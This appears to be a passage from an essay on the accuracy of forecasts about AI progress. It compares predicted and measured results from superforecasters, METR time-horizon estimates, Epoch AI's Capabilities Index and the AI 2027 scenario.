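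Across four AI tests in the tournament, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. These averages are more informative than a single miss, which a critic could have picked because it was striking. They suggest that the forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. They don't show that progress broke its trend, because the forecasters may have underestimated a trend that was already there.

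The pace at Anthropic surprised METR's staff, according to Zvi. Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. The confidence interval for the growth in index scores, 1.5 to 2.8, is above that range, though the wider range for METR's overall estimate starts at 1.3.

Some forecasts use one measure of ability to predict another. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) predicted a horizon of about 16 hours for Mythos before METR published one. METR's figure of "at least 16 hours" is compatible with this forecast, but it would also have been compatible with a forecast of 40 hours.

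Epoch AI's predictions are easier to check. Aigazine reports that Epoch used its Capabilities Index to predict time horizons of 2.6 hours for Opus 4.5, 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2 and 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro. METR's January and February values were 5.3, 6.6 and about four hours, respectively. Gemini 3 Pro, which Epoch predicted would have the longest horizon of the three, had the shortest in METR's results.

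The index had matched METR's earlier results with an R² of 0.92 (1 would be a perfect fit). But those results ranged from minutes to hours, and a formula can fit such a wide range closely and still be wrong by a factor of two for any one model. That error is one doubling, more than the 0.62 doublings by which Opus 4.6 exceeded the recent trend. An analyst using such forecasts as the comparison set should therefore expect misses of this size even when nothing unusual has happened.

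The same forecast can also prove too slow by one measure and too fast by another. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI systems that speed up AI research until they far surpass humans. Zvi finds progress several months ahead of the scenario based on the pace of research at Anthropic, but Naam finds it well behind based on the length of real tasks that models complete at OpenAI.
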